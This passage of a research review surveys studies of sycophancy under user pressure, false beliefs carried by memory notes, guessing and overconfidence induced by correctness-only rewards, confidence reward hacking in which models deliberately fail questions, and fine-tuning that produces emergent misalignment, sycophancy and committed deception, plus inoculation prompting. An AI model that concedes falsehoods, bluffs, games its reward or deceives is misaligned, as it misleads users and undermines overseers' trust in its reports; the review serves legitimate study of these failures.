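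Shnaidman then compared ways of undoing the damage, and counted a pairing as recovered only if five measures, including accuracy and Δ, returned close to the values they had without pressure.

| What happened after the pressure | Pairings that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages | 2 of 14 |
| The user admitted the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| The model was asked to check its answer | 3 of 14 |
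| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Shnaidman deleted the conversation | 14 of 14 |

The criterion is strict enough that Qwen2.5-14B fails it on TruthfulQA with a Δ of under 4 points. The perfect score for deletion is also expected, because deletion removes all of the pressure from the context. Still, the average carry-over of 30 points is large, and the length of the conversation does not explain it. A neutral conversation had almost no effect, and false statements that no user argued for left a Δ of only 5 to 17 points.

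We can't tell from this experiment whether the model's own answers did any of the harm. The conversation included both the user's arguments and the model's replies, and Shnaidman notes that the design does not separate their effects. The test also gave the models no way to decline. The models have at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so current leading models may recover better.

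There are some signs that models take back concessions even while the user is still insisting. In Yang's experiment, the models endorsed the user's answer at some point in 16.5% of conversations but at the end of only 13.2%, so they had taken back about one concession in five.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, for the finding that models often go on agreeing once they have yielded. This finding doesn't show that the effect persists after the pressure stops, because SycEval used a series of increasingly strong rebuttals, as *PARROT* (2025) describes, and the models were still under pressure when they continued to agree.

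### New sessions with stored memories

A false claim can reach a new session if software saves it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked models a related question, giving them either the full conversation or the short notes a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

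| GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer | Moral questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The notes did more harm than the conversation they came from, apparently because they kept the user's opinion and dropped the objections to it. When the assistant in the first conversation had argued against the misconception, the rate for Mem0 on moral questions barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user had also accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%, perhaps because the memory system wrote the retraction into the notes in place of the original claim.

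This supports the idea that a summary can do lasting damage when it omits the information that would expose a falsehood. But the notes recorded the user's beliefs, and nobody has shown that a model's own forced answer would do the same harm in a later session. It might well do so if a memory system saved the answer without its context.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models when stored beliefs could bias an answer. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and kept the most effective ones. The figure shows that nearly every model is vulnerable, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

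### Whether one concession leads to another

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a model that has given way once becomes more likely to give way on an unrelated question. There also seem to be no studies of what happens when the user changes the subject. Both would be needed to tell whether the model has become more sycophantic in general or only sticks to one false claim.

The existing conversations offer only indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues found that 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end began right after the first push, and that models which resisted the first push usually resisted the rest. That could mean that yielding once makes a model more likely to keep yielding, but the same pattern would appear if models gave in more easily on some questions than on others. Tang and colleagues found that a partial concession did not reliably predict a later collapse,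 which is some evidence against the first explanation.

Their collapse rates can also help show whether sustained pressure makes a model more likely to collapse. The risk on questions where the model has not yet collapsed is a better measure of this than the total, which would rise even if the risk stayed constant. A constant 5% risk per turn would produce collapses on 72% of questions by turn 25. For Claude Sonnet 5, the risk on remaining questions was 34% between turns 6 and 10 (20 of 58) but only 7% between turns 21 and 25 (2 of 28). Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed on 51% of questions in the first five turns and on 86% of the remaining questions between turns 6 and 10. Sustained pressure may therefore have made Gemini more likely to collapse, while Claude seems to have abandoned its weakest positions early and kept most of the others.

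## Training that rewards an answer every time

Unlike an insistent user, a training reward can change how a model answers in every later conversation. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer. This gives the model an incentive to guess, and training can make guessing a habit.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe a widely used training method called GRPO. The model writes several replies to each question, and the update depends on how each reply compares with the rest of the group:

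advantage = (r − m) / σ

Here r is the reply's reward, m is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a hard problem, of which one is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two admit that it doesn't know. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other reply gets 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess then has an advantage of 2.6 and the other seven replies each have −0.38, so the update discourages the two admissions as much as the five errors. If all eight replies had received 0, the model would have had no difference in reward to learn from. A question that the model can never answer therefore does little to teach it to stop abstaining. If training makes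 a model answer such questions, it probably learned to do so from questions where its guesses were sometimes correct.

### Training on solvable problems only

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had solutions. They used three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to about 8 billion parameters. With every question, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, so the pressure to answer came only from the reward.

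Song and colleagues then tested the models on problems that can't be answered as written. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers began with 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

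Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other three models declined at most 1% of these problems after training.

Training only on mathematics also made the models less likely to decline factual questions. Song and colleagues tested them on 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. The tests used new conversations, and the prompt allowed the model to decline. Refusals still fell in all four models, which ended up declining between 1% and 16% of the questions.

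The size of the drop is less certain. The models rarely declined to answer even before this training, and a refusal counted only if the exact words "I don't know" appeared in the answer box. A model that explained why nobody could locate all aliens, but put something else in the box, would not have counted as refusing. Part of the drop may therefore reflect what the models learned to write in the box.

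### Abstention after each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of abstention. It combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and a language model judged whether each reply expressed uncertainty, asked for missing details or otherwise avoided a definite answer. The judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

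They also tested Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Comparing these copies can show which stage changed the model's behaviour.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rose for most kinds of question, but fell sharply when the context lacked key details |
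| Preference training | Pairs of replies, one of them preferred | Tended to rise for most kinds of question |
| Verifiable rewards | Correct answers to mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check | Fell |

The reward for correct answers was therefore not the only cause. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example answers reduced abstention on questions with missing details because the training data contained few such questions. A larger version with 70 billion parameters had similar results.

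In AbstentionBench's best-known result, abstention fell by an average of 24% after training for reasoning. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. Because both learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on solutions that another model had written, the Tülu comparison is better evidence about the effect of the reward.

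Kirichenko and colleagues found that most abstentions were appropriate, so the drop in abstention was not simply a useful correction of overcautious models. A prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary refusals. The reasoning models could therefore still abstain, but did so less readily without such a prompt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that reasoning models often recognise a flawed problem and answer it anyway.

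In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about Minecraft features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it admitted that it lacked the answer.

Thirteen of the models could run with reasoning on or off. When they had no documents to consult, reasoning reduced these admissions in eight of the models, by an average of 14 percentage points, and significantly increased them in none. Instead, the models often denied that the feature existed. If such denials count as abstentions, the result changes. The weights were also the same in both modes, so this comparison concerns how models use their reasoning and can't isolate an effect of training.

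### Confidence after correctness-only training

A model that guesses more can still be well calibrated if it expresses low confidence in its guesses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model does this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs, but removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Only correct answers earned a reward, so the model often had to guess or use outside knowledge.

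On six other benchmarks, the training barely changed accuracy, which was 53.3% before and 53.9% after. The Brier score of the model's stated confidence worsened from 0.41 to 0.46. Because accuracy was nearly the same, harder questions or fewer correct answers cannot explain the worse Brier score.

A model that always stated 100% confidence would score 0.46 at this accuracy, because it would be wrong 46% of the time and each error would add a squared difference of 1. The trained model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. It had probably come to state almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. But training had not rewarded it for stating confidence, so it may have been filling in an unfamiliar field without using the information it had about its own reliability.

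The same model's Brier score improved from 0.53 to 0.37 on the benchmark closest to its training, because its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Researchers who tested only the trained subject could therefore have reported better calibration and missed the damage in other subjects.

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness reward, its average confidence on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This confidence seems to come from the probabilities of the tokens in its answers rather than from a number the model stated. Their results for five mathematics benchmarks include both kinds of confidence.

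Expected calibration error divides answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Group b contains n_b of the N answers. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

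| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when also stating a confidence | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Calibration error, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Calibration error fell by both measures, mostly because the model got more answers right. But both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the stated confidence became nearly useless for it. Ma and colleagues emphasise a rise in overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362, which they measure only where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, overconfidence can't exceed the ordinary calibration error, but the reported figure does, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

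Token probabilities can become extreme under this reward because always choosing the most likely answer earns the most on average. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always chooses A earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though the evidence still gives A only a 60% chance of being right.

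The argument does not apply to stated confidence, because a correctness reward does not depend on it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration does not emerge from such a reward and must be trained separately. Many models are also badly calibrated before this training, so the reward should not be blamed for all of their overconfidence.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Song and colleagues repaired much of the damage by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding only "I don't know" on those. The model trained without this change is a better control than the untrained one, because it received the same kind of training with the same number of problems.

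| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on GSM8K, school mathematics | 90% | 85% |
| Correct on MATH-500, harder problems | 72% | 72% |
| Correct on AMC23, competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The repair worked almost as well for two of the other models, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, declined only 4% of the word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training. But when half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell to about 25%, from 36% with none.

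Song and colleagues measured the 99% refusal rate only on factual questions that had no answers, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. On the mathematics benchmarks, extra refusals would have lowered accuracy, but they did not separate refusals from wrong answers. The results therefore can't support their conclusion that the models had learned the limits of their own knowledge, at least for facts.

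The reward also gave the models no reason to admit ignorance of a solvable problem, because "I don't know" still earned nothing there, just like a wrong answer. It rewarded recognising defective questions, which is a different skill from recognising that a valid question is too hard. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a stricter reward, which also considers whether the model explains what is missing, and an evaluation that includes answerable questions.

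Developers can instead reward an admission of ignorance on any question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* reports experiments with medical multiple-choice questions in which a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a value r. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is higher than r only when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table compares this break-even point with what the models did.

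| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for declining gives no incentive to decline, and neither model did. When the reward was 0.3, Granite declined every question, although it had originally answered 47% of them correctly. It learned to earn the guaranteed reward without learning which questions it could answer.

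Qwen did better. Before training, with no option to decline, it got 67.5% of the questions right and 32.5% wrong. For every 100 questions, training with a reward of 0.3 removed about 22 wrong answers but also about 20 right ones. Declining the same number at random would have removed about 13 wrong answers and 28 right ones, so the model was somewhat selective. These estimates are rough because the test had only around 100 questions.

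### Whether abstention training only moves the threshold

A model can make fewer errors just by answering less often, so a fair comparison has to hold the share of questions answered constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. They compared abstention training with a simple alternative, in which the original model answers everything and a separate program withholds the answers with the lowest confidence.

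They split the error rate among answered questions into three parts:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is the share of questions answered after the change. G_ans is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of new errors, divided by the number of answered questions. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

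Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the new one answers 80 and declines 20. If the original would have got 17 of those 20 wrong, 23 errors remain in the 80 answers, an error rate of about 29%. If training also corrects a net 5 errors per 100 answered questions, the rate falls to about 24%, but only this second improvement requires better answers.

The main abstention method in the comparison was TruthRL, which by default gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL had an average error rate of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the original models with the separate program. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, since it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Of the questions it declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6%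 of those the program declined.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and refitted a probe to each trained model to decide which answers to withhold. The error rate was 26.0% at the same answer rates. Across several versions of TruthRL, the probe method had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. On these factual questions, the sceptic seems mostly right, since abstention training did not improve on a good external filter.

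Moving the threshold is still useful if the model declines mostly where it would have been wrong, because a person using it without an external filter benefits when it says "I don't know". If abstention training mostly makes a model use information it already has, correctness-only training may mostly make it ignore that information. That would be more consistent with the predicted drop in the threshold for answering than with a loss of self-knowledge. But the ordinary confidence signals often weakened after accuracy training, especially in Llama, so the threshold may not be the only thing that changes.

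### Rewarding accurate confidence

Rewards can also keep the model answering and teach it to say how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence q from the correctness reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The value of "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

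p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p, and the average reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, an honest confidence of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.09, while a bluff at 0.9 gets −0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, slightly less than the honest guess. This reward therefore trains a model to answer "June" and add that the chance of being right is one in twelve, rather than to stay silent.

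Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on the same questions with missing paragraphs. These are the average results on six benchmarks outside the training subject:

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The new reward prevented the damage and made the model much better calibrated than it had been before training. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, its calibration error on other subjects was 0.25 with the new reward, 0.49 with the correctness reward, and 0.45 before training.

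They also tested whether the improvement came from instructions to reason about uncertainty. Adding these instructions to the model trained for correctness only reduced its calibration error on other subjects from 0.46 to 0.39. Removing them from the model trained with the calibration reward raised its error from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A calibration error of 0.21 is still large. At this accuracy, a model that stated 56% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.25, not much worse than the trained model's 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

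Findings differ on whether the calibration reward makes answers less accurate. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 32.8% of the 2024 examination problems right with this reward, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training. *RL-ARC* (2026) also describes such a loss as common. But across Ma's five benchmarks, the model trained with the calibration reward averaged 56.5% and the correctness-only model 57.4% when both had to state a confidence. The correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when it did not have to state one, so most of the 3.9-point gap between that score and 56.5% seems to come from asking for a confidence.

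Ma and colleagues explain the loss by proving that, in an overconfident model, the update that best improves accuracy can conflict with the update that best improves calibration. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which concerns the best possible result rather than the steps towards it. To avoid the conflict, they reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward changes only the part of the reply it scores. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this gave 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128.

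Supervised training on calibrated examples is another option, but calibration error alone is a poor target. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such training cut calibration error outside the training subject from 0.47 to 0.25, which means the model's confidence was closer to its average accuracy. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

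### How models exploit confidence rewards

The correctness term in the reward is essential because a reward based only on the Brier score can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, averages −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence scores 0.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets with the Brier score as the only reward. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four, which they call confidence reward hacking. Some of their models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, even on questions they could have answered.

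A subtler version appears when developers include a reward for correctness but put too much weight on calibration. If they multiply the squared error by k, an honest answer earns an average of

p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, this is p², which is never negative. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, so the model does better by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong.

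Tan and colleagues tested both weights on a version of the missing-paragraph task.

| Accuracy | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Calibration reward, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Calibration reward, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The proportional loss with k = 2 was greatest on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. But the same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. The formula shows when giving up would earn more reward, but not whether a particular model will learn to give up during training.

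Damani and colleagues' reward is therefore safe from this trick, both in theory and in these tests. It still depends on a grader that can recognise a correct answer, because wrong labels would teach the model the wrong confidence.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can also train a model to give unfounded answers. Even a true example answer can do this if the fact never appeared in the model's earlier training, because the example then teaches the model to answer a question without the knowledge to do so.

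According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned new facts more slowly than facts that fitted their existing knowledge. Once the models had learned the new facts, they could make more errors about things they had known before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related findings that errors increase with the share of new facts in the training data, and that names learned as answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

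One explanation is that models imitate their training examples. The 2025 paper cites an analysis in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples had responded to such questions. If those examples always gave a specific name or date, the model would learn to produce one, whereas examples that said "I don't know" should teach it to decline.

Another explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares this explanation with two others, imitation and a lack of capacity, and finds that interference is a main cause. A model stores related facts in overlapping ways, so learning one can damage another, and the damage grows with the overlap. Two methods reduced the damage. Self-distillation kept the model's outputs close to what they were before training. Freezing some of the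 weights worked when the model needed to learn a task but no new facts.

If interference is the main cause, many of the extra errors reflect lost knowledge rather than a greater tendency to guess. But interference doesn't explain why the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Imitation could explain that, since a model trained only on examples with an answer has had no practice in declining.

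## Whether training on unfounded answers spreads to wider dishonesty

A model that learns to guess when it should decline might also become dishonest in other ways, such as lying about things it knows or agreeing with users who are wrong. The main reason to expect this is a series of experiments in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

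### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, although its new training data contained only code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were harmful or hostile in this way, and the figure rose to 65% when the prompt resembled a programming task. This spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

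Betley and colleagues trained one control model on secure code written for the same requests. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the answers were identical and only the reason for giving them had changed.

Training answers don't have to be harmful to cause wider misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. This produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Forced guesses may therefore be unsafe training data even if nobody means any harm by them.

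### Wrong answers and later honesty

Emergent misalignment covers many kinds of bad behaviour. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty in particular. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers in code, mathematics or medical advice. For each subject, the model trained on correct answers was the control.

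They used two benchmarks. MASK first asks a question neutrally to find out what the model takes to be true, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. DeceptionBench checks whether the final answer contradicts a belief that the model has expressed in its reasoning. These are the DeceptionBench results:

| Share of deceptive answers | Correct data | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
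|---|---|---|---|
| Code, all categories | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics, all categories | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine, all categories | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Code, sycophancy only | 12.5% | 23.3% | 34.9% |
| Mathematics, sycophancy only | 16.3% | 20.9% | 32.6% |
| Medicine, sycophancy only | 14.0% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Sycophancy was higher after training on wrong data than on correct data in all six comparisons. The percentages imply only about 43 sycophancy questions, so any single difference could be partly luck, but the agreement across subjects is less likely to be. The overall rate changed less consistently. After training on severely wrong code, it was about the same as before any training (26.9%), and subtly wrong mathematics barely changed it.

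The MASK results mostly agree. On requests for facts, the model's honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On requests for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

Hu and colleagues then mixed incorrect medical advice into ordinary instruction data. When 1% of the examples were bad, Qwen2.5-7B's MASK score was 25% lower than before training and over 30% lower than after training on the ordinary data alone. The same share lowered Llama's score by only 8% from its original level. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% with clean data to 22.8% with 2% bad data, a difference of about seven questions in 180. Llama's rate was 30.6% with 30% bad data but only 26.7% with 50%, so the 30%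 result is weak evidence of a threshold. The mixtures did not make either model noticeably worse at mathematics or programming, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

Another of their experiments is closer to pressure from users. Simulated clients talked to an AI therapist and rated its replies, and the model then trained on the highest-rated conversations. Some clients wanted approval for bad ideas, such as starting to drink again. The trained model's deception rate was 27.9% when no clients wanted such approval, 30.5% when a tenth did, and 36.5% when all did. The first increase is too small to mean much by itself.

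### Deceiving with more conviction

Training can also change how firmly a model stands by a deceptive answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked a model how likely its answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). A single confidence score can mix up the two. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical one of two options. The examples included no confidence ratings and no instruction to deceive. The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with the original, using only questions that both had answered deceptively.

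| Qwen3-32B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers with high commitment, DeceptionBench | 5% | 40% |
| Deceptive answers with high commitment, MASK | 8% | 37% |
| Picked the deceptive reply as the one it would give, DeceptionBench | 31% | 74% |
| Recognised its own deceptive replies | 88–95% | 95–99% |

(This DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios and is not the benchmark of the same name that Hu and colleagues used.) Average commitment rose by about 0.1 on both benchmarks, and reported belief hardly moved. The model had become more ready to defend these answers but still rated them as unlikely to be true. This fits a general shift towards dishonesty better than a change in belief. The rise in commitment also matters because, in a blind comparison of two deceptive replies, readers said they would rather follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

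Asad and colleagues used a weaker control than Hu and colleagues did. They compared the trained model with an untrained one rather than with a model trained on 22,000 ethical choices, so some of the extra commitment might come from training on short, decisive answers of any kind.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. Two of these models, based on Gemma and Qwen, gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Training on false facts can apparently lead a model to report believing them as well as to state them, whereas training on bad choices left reported belief low. A model trained on forced answers could resemble either case, depending on whether it mainly learns the invented details or the habit of inventing them.

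### How a sincere guess differs

Nearly all of these training answers were deliberately wrong or unethical. A sincere guess, by contrast, is the model's best answer, is sometimes right, and misleads only if the model presents it as knowledge. Marks and colleagues propose that models learn from an example by inferring what sort of character would write it. If so, flawed code with no warning suggests a malicious writer, whereas a bad guess at a birthday suggests at most an overconfident one. Hu and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong answers, which look more like honest mistakes, still increased sycophancy, but those answers were also chosen because they were wrong.

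In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used milder data, training five small models on either the correct answers to a set of questions or plausible wrong ones. A simple classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly from their internal activity. But fine-tuning strongly changes this activity whatever the data contain, and the classifier did little better than chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. The difference it found therefore depended on the wording of the questions and is poor evidence of general dishonesty. Zolfaghari did not test whether the models lied about other subjects.

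Reinforcement learning for correct answers comes closer to sincere guessing, because the model writes the guesses itself and gets no reward for wrong ones. But the experiments on such training measured refusals and calibration, not whether the model would contradict something it knew. None of the experiments described here trains a model only on sincere guesses and then tests its honesty in other settings, so the idea that training a model to bluff can lead it to lie is still an inference from more extreme training data.

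### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Betley's teaching control suggests that giving the model an innocent explanation for its bad answers could limit the spread. In inoculation prompting, developers do this by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. They train on the same answers as before, then leave the request out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both in its answers generally. When every training prompt contained the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the prompts for the Spanish half contained the instruction, the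 model later reliably answered in French.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and the unusual tastes. The instruction greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

Changing the prompt is not enough by itself. For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that an instruction saying the model's code often has subtle errors worked, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

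Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning shows why this is plausible. If the model gives the next token of the example answer a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the push on that token's score is proportional to

1 − p

If a model has a 2% probability of writing a flawed line of code, training on that line gives a push of 0.98 (one minus the probability). If an instruction to write flawed code raises the probability to 80%, the push falls to 0.2, and the model can fit the example mostly by following instructions, which it already does.

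Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether, as this idea predicts, the instructions that best produce the bad behaviour before training are also the best at containing it. The two effects had a correlation of 0.90 in one experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others. Contrary to the prediction, inoculation reduced cheating in the base version of Qwen 2 even though none of the instructions had produced any cheating before training. The instructions may have made cheating more likely but not likely enough to appear, or the explanation may be incomplete.

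In one experiment on sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B, a small model, on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to an arithmetic problem and the model praised it. The user was right every time, but the model also learned to approve wrong solutions. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, both on the same kind of problem and on others, but most instructions to praise the user did not.

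A possible reason is that "the above solution is correct" was true in the training data. With that line in the prompt, an accurate assistant would agree, so the example is only weak evidence that the assistant wants to please. An instruction to praise explains only the tone. But this reason does not explain all of the method's fragility, such as why "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

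This suggests that the wording of the training prompt could matter a good deal for forced answers. Song and colleagues told their models to admit ignorance but rewarded only correct answers, so guessing went against the instructions. That is roughly the opposite of inoculation. If the prompt were "always give your best guess, even if you have no idea", guessing would follow the instructions, and the habit might spread less to ordinary prompts. This is a prediction, since neither inoculation paper tested reinforcement learning or training on guesses.

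### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation often hides the behaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and then tested it with other instructions. It gave misaligned answers even when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction did not produce misaligned answers from the original model or from one trained on secure code. The teaching control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing material for a class.

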